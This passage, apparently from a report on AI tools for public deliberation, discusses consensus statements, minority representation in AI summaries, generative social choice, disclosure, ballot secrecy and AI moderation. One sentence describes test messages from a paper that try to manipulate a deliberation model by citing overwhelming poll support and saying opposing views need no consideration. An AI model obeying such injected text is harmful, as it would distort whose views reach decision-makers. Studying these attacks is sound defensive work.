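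These replies answer the charge of forced consensus better than the charge of isolation. If deliberation means that people give each other reasons, the Habermas Machine provides only a limited version of it, because people's reasons reach others only after a model has edited them. In the experiment, participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Perhaps the machine had put their view more clearly than they could, or perhaps their view had changed without their noticing. These figures measure satisfaction with a text, and a town that wants its residents to understand each other will also need to bring them together.

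Conflict may also be legitimate. Palomo Hernández points to political theorists, including Chantal Mouffe, who regard conflict as an unavoidable part of politics. Suppose the tenants above the shops want quiet and the bar owners want to stay open late. Both might agree that noise should be "reasonable" even though the bars still keep the tenants awake at two in the morning. A report that emphasized this agreement would favor the bar owners, because it would make the existing arrangement look settled.

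This is a strong argument against showing only agreement, but agreement is still useful. The tenants and the bar owners have to share a street whatever the council decides, and it helps both to know that they would accept the same rule about deliveries. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, Polis is meant to help participants see where people who think differently tend to stand, as well as where they overlap. A fair display would show the dispute over closing time and the agreement about deliveries on the same page, in the same size type.

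### What belongs beside a claim of agreement

When a tool reports that residents agree on something, the council needs to know how many people voted on the statement, how many supported it overall, and how many did so in each group. It also needs to know how the software formed the groups, and whether the statement would still rank near the top with a different grouping or score. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes and to state their priorities explicitly. The tool should show predicted votes separately from votes people cast. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* proposes letting participants see and correct the preferences a model has attributed to them.

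If a model wrote the statement, the report should label it as a model's draft and give the strength of support, since slight agreement from everyone is different from strong agreement from most. Printing the first winning draft next to the revision would let readers see what the critiques changed. Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options, because a single recommendation can anchor people's thinking. Generative social choice, a related method, produces a set of statements for a similar purpose.

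Organisers can check for vagueness by adapting the idea behind Dong and colleagues' measure and asking the participants themselves about two or three concrete cases. For example, would the statement they have just endorsed allow a van to deliver at noon, or a disabled driver to park outside the pharmacy? If supporters disagree about these cases, they have agreed on the wording but still need to settle the policy.

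A tool should also be able to report that it found no agreement. A ranked list always has something at the top, and a system built to write group statements will always write one. The council could set a minimum before anyone votes, such as majority support in every group. In the two-group example, neither full closure nor Saturday closure would have passed that test, so the list would have been empty and the council would have known it still had a dispute to settle.

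## How should minority views appear, and who should speak for them?

Once the council knows it has a dispute to settle, it needs to hear from the smaller side as well as the larger one. Suppose 100 residents respond to its consultation, including 20 shopkeepers who want to keep the cars and three people who can't walk far and need to park outside the pharmacy. Any decent count will pick up the shopkeepers, but a summary can easily leave out the other three people's reason, which is serious but shared by few.

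### How much do summaries lose?

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI summaries cover the opinions they summarise. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping and tariffs. Eighteen language models then summarised sets of 10 to 300 opinions.

Nobody could check every summary against every opinion by hand, so Zhu and colleagues built an automatic evaluator, DeliberationJudge. Five models wrote 750 summaries, and another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated one summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with a second summary. The researchers trained a small language model on 80% of these judgements and tested it on the rest. Its scores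 correlated with people's own at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose model's scores correlated at about 0.20.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001.

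The loss is consistent but small, and the evaluator agrees only moderately with people. It is also unclear how much the missing opinions mattered. The two methods identified mostly different people. Some who felt they were in a minority had written hesitant answers, such as that they needed more data on tariffs. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary can omit that without being unfair to anyone. An average gap of 0.04 could mean that every minority view is represented slightly less accurately, or that most are represented well and a few are left out.

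AI summaries of parliamentary debates can leave some speakers out. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and software compared the reconstruction with the original. Two small models often omitted speakers from the middle of a debate entirely. Anthropic's Claude models favoured early speakers, while speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least. Speakers of less widely used languages were represented less well, even when the models worked from official English translations. Left-of-centre speakers received fuller coverage, most clearly from the Claude models.

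Breaking the work into steps reduced the bias about speaking order, but telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not. In the most effective version, a model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals. It then combined the summaries under each heading and wrote the final report from those. This helped with every model, but it did not remove the differences between languages or parties. Zhu and colleagues found no order effect in the two models they checked, perhaps because short survey answers are easier to handle than speeches.

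Models have improved quickly since then and may now lose less, but *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how fairly its news summaries reflected the balance of their sources. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), Najera, Moon and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on an American rule about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four could tell support from opposition, with an average accuracy of 93 to 96%. But when they named each comment's main argument, one model averaged 137 different themes and another 237, and all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of comments.

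A fixed list of 17 categories raised that agreement to 30%, but the models' accuracy in choosing a category ranged from 41% to 70%. The study measures differences between models, not how much any of them lost. Still, it shows that a tool's ability to tell "for" from "against" is a poor guide to whether it will preserve a minority's reasons.

### Why common points crowd out serious ones

A one-page summary has little space, and it is easy to choose which views to include by how often people express them. Language models may make minority views even more likely to be left out because they tend towards typical answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) named this tendency "generative monoculture", meaning that a model's output is less varied than the human writing it learned from. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers have most consistently traced it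 to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays from New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. In the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' essays. When asked for variety, the five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. A model summarising comments should do better because it has them in front of it, but the models in this study missed rare arguments more often than common ones.

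Lazar and Manuali worry that a summary of a public consultation could miss the best idea anyone had, or a warning that the policy will seriously harm a few people. Human analysts miss things too, but Lazar and Manuali expect different analysts' errors to partly cancel out, and an analyst can be held to account. A single model can repeat the same error in every consultation. That argument is stronger for a national government with one standard tool than for a small town where one tired officer reads everything.

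Giving every view equal space would also mislead the council. The evaluation instructions in *WARP* (2026), which concerns summaries of community opinion, call it misleading to give a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority. Having a model count how often each opinion occurs before it writes might help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this can improve coverage of minority opinions, though less reliably with smaller models.

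Counting comments shows a council how common a concern is, but not how seriously it affects the people who raise it. A tool could therefore list separately any comments that describe a risk to someone's health, home or livelihood, however few people raise it, and print the number of people beside each. Officials would still need to read some of the other comments, because a model that overlooks a serious point in a summary may also leave it off the list.

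### A guarantee for groups above a certain size

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to guarantee in advance that a report will not ignore certain groups. The method turns many written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that each express a whole viewpoint. In 2025, Revel and Pénigaud called it the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

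The method queries a language model in two ways. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how person i would rate statement α, giving a number, uᵢ(α). In a generative query, the model tries to write a new statement that a given number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. If that number is 20, the model looks for the statement whose twentieth-highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

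The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the method matches each statement to an equal share of the people, n/k, give or take rounding. Write ω(i) for the statement matched to person i. The slate meets the standard if there is no group S, statement α and rating θ for which all of these hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

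If a group is large enough to deserve a statement and its members could agree on one, at least one of them must end up with a statement at least as good as that one.

With 100 residents and five statements, the threshold is 20 people, so the shopkeepers just reach it. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 6 and all 20 would give "Keep the street open to cars" at least a 5. The rule then requires the slate to match at least one of them to a statement that he or she rates at 5 or more. People often summarise this by saying that the group is owed a statement, which slightly overstates the requirement.

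To build the slate, the method finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest, adds it, sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest and repeats the search among the remaining 80. This guarantees that at least one of the 20 shopkeepers rates a statement on the slate at 5 or more. When the method first sets a shopkeeper aside, all 20 shopkeepers are still available, so it could choose their statement, which all of them rate at 5 or more. If it chooses another statement, the 20 people it sets aside, including that shopkeeper, must all rate that one at 5 or more too.

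The proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly and can consider everyone's views at once. Fish and colleagues show that no method could guarantee the result for 100 people if the model could draw on the views of at most 16 of them at a time when writing a statement. This matters for any tool that processes comments in small batches, because a minority may be spread thinly across them. A large enough random sample can solve the problem if people's opinions follow some regular structure, as real opinions probably do.

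Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allow for mistakes. If predicted ratings are off by up to β points and the generated statements fall short by up to δ, the guarantee holds only within 2β + δ points and may require a larger group. Predictions that are off by one point could therefore leave a group two points worse off, which is the difference between a statement that captures its view "excellently" and one that captures it "well".

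For a revised version of their paper, Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024 with GPT-4o and 100 Americans, who described their views on abortion. The model's predictions of how people would rate a statement were off by 0.93 points on average. Another 100 people then rated the five finished statements. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible, and 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

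That figure is less impressive given that 78 people gave one of the top two ratings to the slate GPT-4o produced when the researchers simply asked it for five statements. Much of the success may come from offering five statements and matching each person with the best one. The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' slate and nine for the simple one, both well below 20. This supports the guarantee but doesn't prove that the researchers' slate met it, because nobody can test every possible statement.

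Lazar and Manuali ask why an outvoted minority should accept a result that a language model produced. Anyone can recount votes, but people can't inspect or reliably repeat the model's steps, and someone might manipulate it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes test messages for such an attack, which cite overwhelming poll support for a policy and add that there is no need to consider opposing views. Lazar and Manuali also say that 16% of people in the abortion trial saw a significant divergence from their views, but this is too harsh, because 15 of those 16 rated their statement "well" or "very well".

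Fish and colleagues propose a check for important decisions. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and organisers would reject the slate if the votes on any of those statements revealed an ignored group of 20. Because the check uses real votes, it answers much of the objection, provided people have time to vote.

A proportional slate doesn't help the three residents who need the pharmacy. Its guarantee depends only on a group's size, so a group of 19 has no claim under it even if the decision would ruin them. Lowering the threshold to three people would take 34 statements, which few councillors would read. The method also can't represent people who never took part. The slate shows the main bodies of opinion well, but it needs the separate list of serious harms beside it.

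### Having a view displayed and being in the room

In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), the political theorist Anne Phillips argued that it matters who voices opinions as well as which opinions get a hearing. If so, even a complete and accurate report of opinions can't replace the people who hold them. Phillips contrasted a politics of ideas, in which only the opinions matter, with a politics of presence, in which members of excluded groups take part themselves. Existing party programmes may leave out concerns that nobody has yet put into words, and when negotiations move beyond what anyone promised, a group needs someone who will press its case. But Phillips didn't think presence was enough, because a female politician, for example, won't necessarily speak for other women or answer to them.

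Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, gave a conditional defence of descriptive representation, meaning representation by people who share a group's characteristics or experiences, in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She thought it most useful where a group distrusts those in power, or where its interests are still unclear. Her example of the second case was Carol Moseley-Braun, who in 1993 was the only Black member of the United States Senate. Moseley-Braun objected to renewing a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. Her colleagues had treated the renewal as routine, but she persuaded enough of them to reverse the vote.

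A survey of prior opinions would probably not have listed that patent as an issue. The same can happen on a smaller scale in the town. An official reads that three residents need to park near the pharmacy and suggests the car park behind the supermarket. Someone who uses a walking frame can reply at once that the path from there is too steep. She can also ask for a delay, find allies among the shopkeepers or refuse a bad compromise. She could do none of this if she were represented only by a line in a report, even an accurate one.

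Mansbridge also warned that descriptive representation can encourage people to believe that all members of a group think alike. One resident with a walking frame does not know what every disabled resident wants. Several members will usually show more of the group's disagreements than one can, but a small assembly chosen by lot may include no one from the group unless the organisers reserve places.

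### Can a model speak as a member of a group?

Organisers who can't find a disabled participant might ask a language model to play one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) tested this kind of substitution with four models, 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They give two reasons to expect it to fail. Online text seldom states its author's identity, so a model asked to speak as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers, which flattens the differences within a group. They found both problems in their experiments, and the remedies they tried reduced but did not eliminate them.

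*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also cites evidence that models represent minority groups' views less accurately and lean towards the views of educated, better-off people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that AI agents modelled on real participants in a deliberation did not change their views in the way those participants did. So even a persuasive transcript of simulated residents talking is poor evidence of what real residents would say.

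The most detailed test, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), uses disputes in which people had something to lose. American federal agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, and the study compared comments people had written in 558 cases with comments models wrote on the same proposals. When GPT-5 and a real commenter addressed the same issue, GPT-5 took the same side as industry 68% of the time and labour unions 61% of the time. When the researchers had it write as seven kinds of stakeholder in turn, it took the unions' side 56% of the time. Some older models did much worse.

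About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of people's points but only 0.8% of those from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. The models also rarely opposed a proposal outright. The models don't account for all of the gap, since other human commenters also disagreed with the unions fairly often, and newer models may narrow it. Even so, simulated union members that seldom mention accidents are bad substitutes for real ones.

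*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) goes further and argues that simulated deliberation is a different kind of thing from real deliberation, because models neither start with a variety of perspectives nor develop one. Better models might weaken that claim, but a simulated resident would still have nothing to lose from the closure and no standing to accept a compromise for real residents.

### Views that would otherwise go unheard

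The alternative to an AI tool is often an evening meeting that carers and night workers can't attend. Tenants who do attend may stay silent if their landlord is in the room. Requiring people to take part in person can therefore favour those with time and confidence, and some residents may share their views only in a private conversation with a chatbot.

Even those who do write in may not know how to make officials listen. In the American data, law firms put 67% of their points in legal terms, and industry put 63% of its points in terms of economic costs and benefits. Agencies have to deal with both kinds of argument. Individuals spread their comments over many kinds of concern, which makes them harder to respond to. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that language models can turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. They can also make institutions'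 documents easier for people to read. In one experiment the paper describes, more than 90% of sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.

This is a good case for using AI to assist people who already have something to say. A resident could describe a bad fall on the path from the car park, and a model could connect it to the council's duties on access. But the final text might leave out the fall, as the generated comments largely left out personal experience, so the council should receive her own words along with the argument.

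The Habermas Machine's revised statements slightly favoured minorities, so AI doesn't always work against them. Simulation also has a modest use. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* found that its agents produced varied arguments on both sides. Organisers could ask a model what a wheelchair user might object to, then ask wheelchair users what is wrong with the list.

### Minority reports and the right to correct a description

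Long before AI, committees recorded dissent in minority reports, where members who disagreed with the main conclusions set out their own reasons and proposals under their own names. In the best-known British example, Beatrice Webb and three other members of the Royal Commission on the Poor Laws rejected the majority's approach to poverty in 1909. The government did not adopt their plan, but the plan influenced later thinking about the welfare state. In 2023, about three-quarters of the members of France's citizens' convention on the end of life supported some form of assisted dying, and the convention's report also presented the opponents' reasons.

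Dissenters decide what a minority report says, unlike a paragraph about them in a summary. An AI tool can help by finding people with similar concerns, putting them in touch if they agree, and producing a first draft, which they should be free to discard. The threshold for submitting a report should be low, since requiring 20 signatures would exclude the same people as the slate did. The town could let any three participants submit half a page, and print the number of signatures at the top so that readers don't mistake a rare view for a common one.

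Most people will never write a minority report, but they can still check how a tool presents their views. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes a system in which a model may extract the argument from a person's text, but the writer sees the result and can contest it before anyone else reads it. Fixed rules then determine which arguments each reader sees, and readers can work out for themselves why they saw them. An AI agent should not approve the wording on the writer's behalf, because the review is meant to let people check for themselves how their views are presented.

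This right should cover only a person's own view. If one member could veto the whole summary, the minority would control how the majority appeared. Nor can any single resident approve a sentence about what "disabled residents" want. Some people will accept any wording that sounds more confident than their own, so the tool should show the original text beside its version and make corrections easy. If it has filed the three residents' comments under "concerns about parking", they should be able to change that to "cannot walk from the car park to the pharmacy" before the council reads it.

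## What should a tool disclose, and what should it withhold?

A resident can correct a sentence about herself, but most of a tool's output isn't about any one person. If a shopkeeper reads that 58% of residents want the street closed, she can't tell from her own comment whether the figure is right or whether other software would have produced a different one. She needs information about both the group and the tool. A council could easily provide only one of these, for example by publishing every comment without explaining how the software chose the top ten.

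| What to disclose | Who needs it most | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **About the group** | | |
| Spread of opinion | Residents and councillors | See how large and how firm each side is |
| Reasons | People who lost | Judge whether the decision answers their case |
| Experiences | People the problem doesn't affect | Learn what others have at stake |
| **About the tool** | | |
| Sources of each claim | Contributors and auditors | Compare the summary with the original words |
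| Model and prompt | Auditors and researchers | Repeat the analysis and look for bias |
| Design choices | Participants, before they start | Decide whether to take part, or ask for a change |
| Uncertainty, including predicted votes | Councillors | Decide how much weight a result can bear |
| Results under another rule or a repeat run | Councillors and people who lost | See whether the outcome depended on the method |

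Revel and Pénigaud want designers to state their choices openly so that people can assess them, consent to them where relevant, and revise them. But Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. Disclosure also fails if nobody can follow it. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute describes a test in which participants found the final report from Polis hard to understand. A council could put the main results and their weak points on one page, and provide the prompts and code separately for those who want to check them.

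### Losing a vote after hearing the other side

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they can see and hear the people behind it. The study recruited 181 people in the United States through an online research platform. About half first spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives, their work and three policies: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and priority for domestic job applicants. A language model then used each transcript to predict the person's support for each policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

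A week later, everyone voted on the proposals. About half then explored a chart that showed each interviewee as a small figure with a pseudonym. Figures further to the right represented people with higher predicted support, and figures higher up represented people with more relevant experience. Clicking on a figure opened a short biography, excerpts from the transcript and clips of the person's own voice. Interviewees could find themselves on the chart and correct their position using a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?" The software prompted each viewer to open three profiles, one each with low, middle and high predicted support.

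This 2 by 2 design produced four groups of 42 to 48 people, who had the interview, the chart, both or neither. On the final page, every participant read that the result was the opposite of how they had voted.

Fulay and colleagues report that, among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of people's answers) and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77. Their sense of having learned about the other participants rose by 1.42, and respect for them by 0.58. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34 and the feeling of being heard by 0.29, though the evidence for these two effects was weaker. Curiosity about the other participants and willingness to interact with them did not rise, perhaps because the chart also showed some viewers how far apart they were. Support for the policies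 hardly changed, even though trust in the outcome rose.

The interview alone increased how heard people felt by 0.51, but it reduced the chart's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and took the defeat harder. This is a problem for using such a chart in a real town, where the people who put in the most time may be the hardest to console.

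The comparison groups saw little more than the result and a brief justification, so the study can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the biographies or the spread of opinion. A plain table of votes and reasons might have produced much of the same effect. The decisions were also simulated and didn't affect anyone's wages.

More troublingly, the researchers made each defeat believable by drawing a lopsided sample from the real interviewees. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd with average predicted support of 41, while opponents saw one with an average of 63. One participant who had wondered whether the percentages were real felt reassured after hearing their own recording. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but a display can therefore raise trust in a result that the organisers fixed in advance, and a council that asks residents how fair its tool seems will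 learn little about whether it is fair.

The experiment also shows why a tool should disclose its prompts and selection rules. The model was prompted to favour personal experiences and avoid statements of opinion when choosing excerpts, because earlier research suggests that experiences bridge political divides better. A viewer who didn't know this might conclude that the other side had stories but no arguments, and one participant did complain about "sob stories". Another rule gave each viewer three featured profiles, one from each part of the scale. On race and gender in hiring, viewers therefore saw one profile from each end, although 17 suitable profiles came from the low end of support and 8 from the high end. Showing both ends equally is easy to defend, as long as viewers know that it doesn't reflect how many profiles came from each.

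### When it helps to see what others think

An accurate chart can correct people's false beliefs about their opponents. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source discussion platform and a randomised experiment that Braley and colleagues ran on one of its features, a chart of all participants' answers. Participants were asked whether the military should act against peaceful protesters. Seeing the chart increased agreement across party lines that peaceful protest deserves protection, and made people more willing to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers had helped build the chart they tested, so an independent replication would be valuable.

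How a tool displays data also matters. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) asked 483 American Democrats and Republicans to guess how far the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. Most guessed far too high. Some then saw only the other party's real average, others saw it with a bar covering the middle 75% of answers, and others saw it with dots showing the full spread. The dots reduced people's own support for such actions the most, and the bar reduced it the least. People who saw the dots also remembered the data best. A bar may suggest that many people hold the views at its ends, whereas dots show how few do. *Correcting Misperceptions of Fundamental Differences Between U.S. Republicans and Democrats* (Wolf and Hanel, 2024) found in three experiments with 2,529 Americans that people saw the parties as more alike after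 seeing charts of their overlapping values.

These corrections are fragile. Markant and colleagues cite a study by Druckman in which the effect disappeared once people also read that opinion polls are uncertain. But a tool that leaves out uncertainty to preserve a good effect is already steering people. A specific warning seems better than silence or a general disclaimer. For example, "We heard from few tenants, so their figure could be well off" shows readers which number to distrust.

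An accurate chart can also show that a conflict is real. If the cyclists and the shopkeepers disagree as much as they feared, the chart will confirm it, and the town will have to deal with the conflict.

### When it makes a group less wise

Suppose the council asks four residents how many vans use the main street before ten each morning, and the true answer is 20. They guess 10, 14, 26 and 38, for an average of 22, which is off by only 2. Now suppose they see one another's guesses and move towards the resident who said 26, because he sounds confident. Their new guesses are 24, 26, 26 and 28. Two residents are now closer to the truth and nobody is further away, but the average is 26, which is off by 6.

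*The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) gives the formula that explains this:

(error of the average)² = average of the individual squared errors − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Before the residents compared notes, the group's squared error was 124 − 120 = 4. Afterwards it was 38 − 2 = 36. Their individual errors shrank, but their diversity shrank more, so their mistakes no longer cancelled out. The four also seemed to agree, which made the worse answer look more reliable. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in groups that start with a shared bias.

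*A normative theory of luck* says that people follow a crowd because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable standing apart. When people answer one after another, the first few answers can sway the rest. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites 2011 work by Lorenz and colleagues for the claim that social influence can amplify shared errors.

Later research is more mixed. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, some studies find herding and others find that groups improve. One reason groups improve is that more accurate people tend to change their answers less, so the others move towards them. Groups also tend to do better when influence is spread out than when it is concentrated in a few members. When software pins a comment to the top of everyone's screen, it concentrates influence.

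Whether to close the street has no true answer of this kind, but herding still makes the count misleading. If half the supporters joined because closure was already winning, the council will overestimate how many people reached that view independently. Even a bare result can move opinion. In five studies reported in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference*, people learned how a citizens' conference had changed its participants' views, without hearing anything new about the merits of the policies. Their opinions shifted on several of them. The researchers welcome this as an inexpensive way to spread the benefits of such conferences, since most people lack time to study policy themselves. Trusting neighbours who spent three weekends on a question can be sensible, but a badly made summary of the conference might move people just as easily.

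### Independent views first, distributions later

A tool can act on both bodies of evidence if it collects people's views before showing them anyone else's. Each resident first answers privately and gives reasons. She might also guess what her neighbours think, because comparing her guess with the real figure makes a false belief easier to notice. Once the round closes, everyone sees the spread of opinion and the reasons behind it. Residents then discuss the question and answer again in private, and the council publishes both sets of answers. If support for closure rises from 52% to 61%, councillors can see that people changed their minds and ask why.

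Fulay and colleagues followed part of this order by having people vote before they saw the chart, and some participants wanted to vote again afterwards. Pei and colleagues' sample set-up also asks for a person's rating on one page and shows the distribution on the next. But their display can update in real time, so someone who has finished can tell a friend who hasn't started what it shows. The order protects everyone's first answer only if the chart stays hidden until the round closes.

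A tool can show residents one another's arguments before it shows how many people agree with each one. Residents need to read the arguments to deliberate, but they can deliberate without the counts. The order of the arguments still matters. In a pilot study that Pei and colleagues describe, people found the process more legitimate, and felt better represented, when the comments they read moved from similar views to different ones than when the order was random. The organiser should tell participants about such an ordering, since it could make even a bad process feel fair.

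Live predictions of support are appropriate in practice sessions. *Agora*, from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, lets people rewrite a policy and watch the predicted support of simulated personas change as they edit. This seems useful for training people to find agreement, because no decision depends on it. In a real consultation, people might start writing to raise the predicted support.

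### What should stay hidden

A running tally encourages herding and can expose individual votes. If the town's website shows 41 to 38 when a resident enters the library to vote and 41 to 39 when she leaves, anyone watching knows how she voted. The council can publish turnout during the vote and withhold the split until voting ends.

The secret ballot protects voters only if none of them can prove how they voted, even those who would be happy to. If a shop worker could print a receipt showing her vote, her employer could ask to see it and could take a refusal as a sign that she had voted against his wishes. Receipts would also make it easier to buy votes, because the buyer could check how the seller had voted.

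The same reasoning doesn't cover people who decide for others. Councillors vote in public because residents have to know whom to hold responsible, and many theorists think that power over people is legitimate only if the reasons for using it are public. A developer's comments on the street plan should also appear under the company's name, so that readers know about its interest.

Predicting people's votes can undermine ballot secrecy even if no one sees their ballots. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the model predicted which side of a proposal people were on correctly 82% of the time, and its scores were off by 17 points on average. It worked from interviews that had asked about the policies directly, so software working from shopping records would probably do worse. But even an unreliable prediction can harm a resident. A correct one reveals what she wanted to keep private, while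 a wrong one may lead her neighbours to hold a vote against her that she never cast, and she can correct them only by revealing her real one. A tool should therefore show a predicted vote only to the person it concerns, let her correct or delete it in private, and show everyone else only totals.

The pseudonyms in the experiment worked among strangers, but in a small town people would recognise the voices. At least one interviewee worried about anonymity, and some held back on sensitive topics. Fulay and colleagues suggest altering recordings to hide who is speaking while keeping the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

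Removing names is not enough to keep votes private in small groups. Suppose a report breaks the vote down by street, and all six households in Mill Row voted against closure. Every reader then knows how each of them voted. Withholding results for groups smaller than ten would hide Mill Row's result, but readers could still work it out if the report gave totals for the whole town and for every other street. The rule also wouldn't protect a group of twelve that voted unanimously. A chart with a dot for each person suits a town of thousands better than a housing cooperative of twelve.

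Minimum group sizes can also erase the minorities that a report ought to include, so the minimum should apply to votes and not to reasons. The council can print that three people cannot walk from the car park to the pharmacy if it leaves out how they voted and they have agreed to the wording. It needs their agreement because neighbours may guess who they are.

### Checking a summary without exposing anyone

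Someone has to be able to trace each claim in a summary back to the comments behind it. People in the experiment wanted this too. One feared that AI might "change my words", and another wanted to check its summaries against the transcripts. But tracing a claim to a comment may also reveal who made the comment.

Platforms can keep names apart from answers. According to Enríquez and colleagues, Polis and deliberation.io verify people's identity, which helps prevent double voting, but let them take part under a pseudonym. Deliberation.io also gives each participant a unique token, so that organisers can follow one person's responses without a name. The token creates a risk, because answers that are harmless separately can together identify someone, such as the only resident who works nights, has twins and lives above the bakery. But anyone who wants to recalculate opinion groups needs to know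 which votes came from the same person.

The council could therefore publish one version and give an independent auditor another. The public version would show how many comments each claim was based on and include a few quotations, with their writers' permission. The auditor, bound to confidentiality, would see the full comments and the linked votes, and could check a random sample instead of reading everything. If the software had put 5% of a large set of comments under the wrong claim, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, which would be reason enough to check more.

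Each contributor could also have a private code that shows where her comment ended up. A binding vote must never come with such a code, because voters could use it to prove how they voted. Comments often hint at a vote too, so the town should store comments and votes separately, and delete the link between names and comments once the time for challenges has passed.

Some conflict between disclosure and privacy will remain. If a resident fell on the path from the car park, the details that make her account convincing, such as the date and the injury, also identify her. She could give them to the auditor alone, and the report could state that the auditor had confirmed a fall on that path. Councillors would then have to trust the auditor about a case they couldn't examine themselves, so she may decide to be identified in order to be believed.

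## Can an AI guide a discussion without replacing it?

A council can publish every resident's reasons without the residents meeting. If they do meet, someone has to run the discussion. Suppose twelve of them join a video call about closing the main street. A good facilitator stops the bar owner when he has talked for long enough, and asks the tenant who hasn't spoken what she thinks. The facilitator also presses a cyclist to explain what he means by "safer", and brings the group back to the street when it drifts on to bin collections. She keeps her opinion of the closure to herself.

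Software can already do part of the work of moderating a discussion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform on which more than 30,000 people deliberated between 2018 and 2025. Its designers looked for a way to automate each guideline given to human moderators at Fishkin's deliberative polls.

| What a human facilitator does | What the Stanford platform does |
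|---|---|
| Shares out the time | Gives each speaker 45 seconds, then turns to the next person in a visible queue |
| Draws out quiet people | Sends a private prompt to anyone who has been silent for about three minutes |
| Keeps to the question | Displays the current topic with arguments for and against |
| Judges when to move on | Polls the group, and moves on anyway if a topic runs 20% over its time |
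| Deals with abuse | Flags it, polls the other participants and passes the case to a human supervisor |

The platform has no moderator character, because its designers want participants to talk to one another. Its prompts come from a prepared list, so it can ask the tenant for her view but can't ask the cyclist what he meant. AI transcribes the speech and tracks which listed arguments the group has discussed least, so that a prompt can mention one of them.

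This may be enough for timekeeping and turn-taking. In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues cite, organisers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

### Help with wording and with thinking

Language models can also help individual participants. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, a language model suggested three rewordings to one person before they sent certain messages. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that others could legitimately disagree, and one was more polite. People could also edit their message or send the original,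 but they accepted a suggestion two-thirds of the time.

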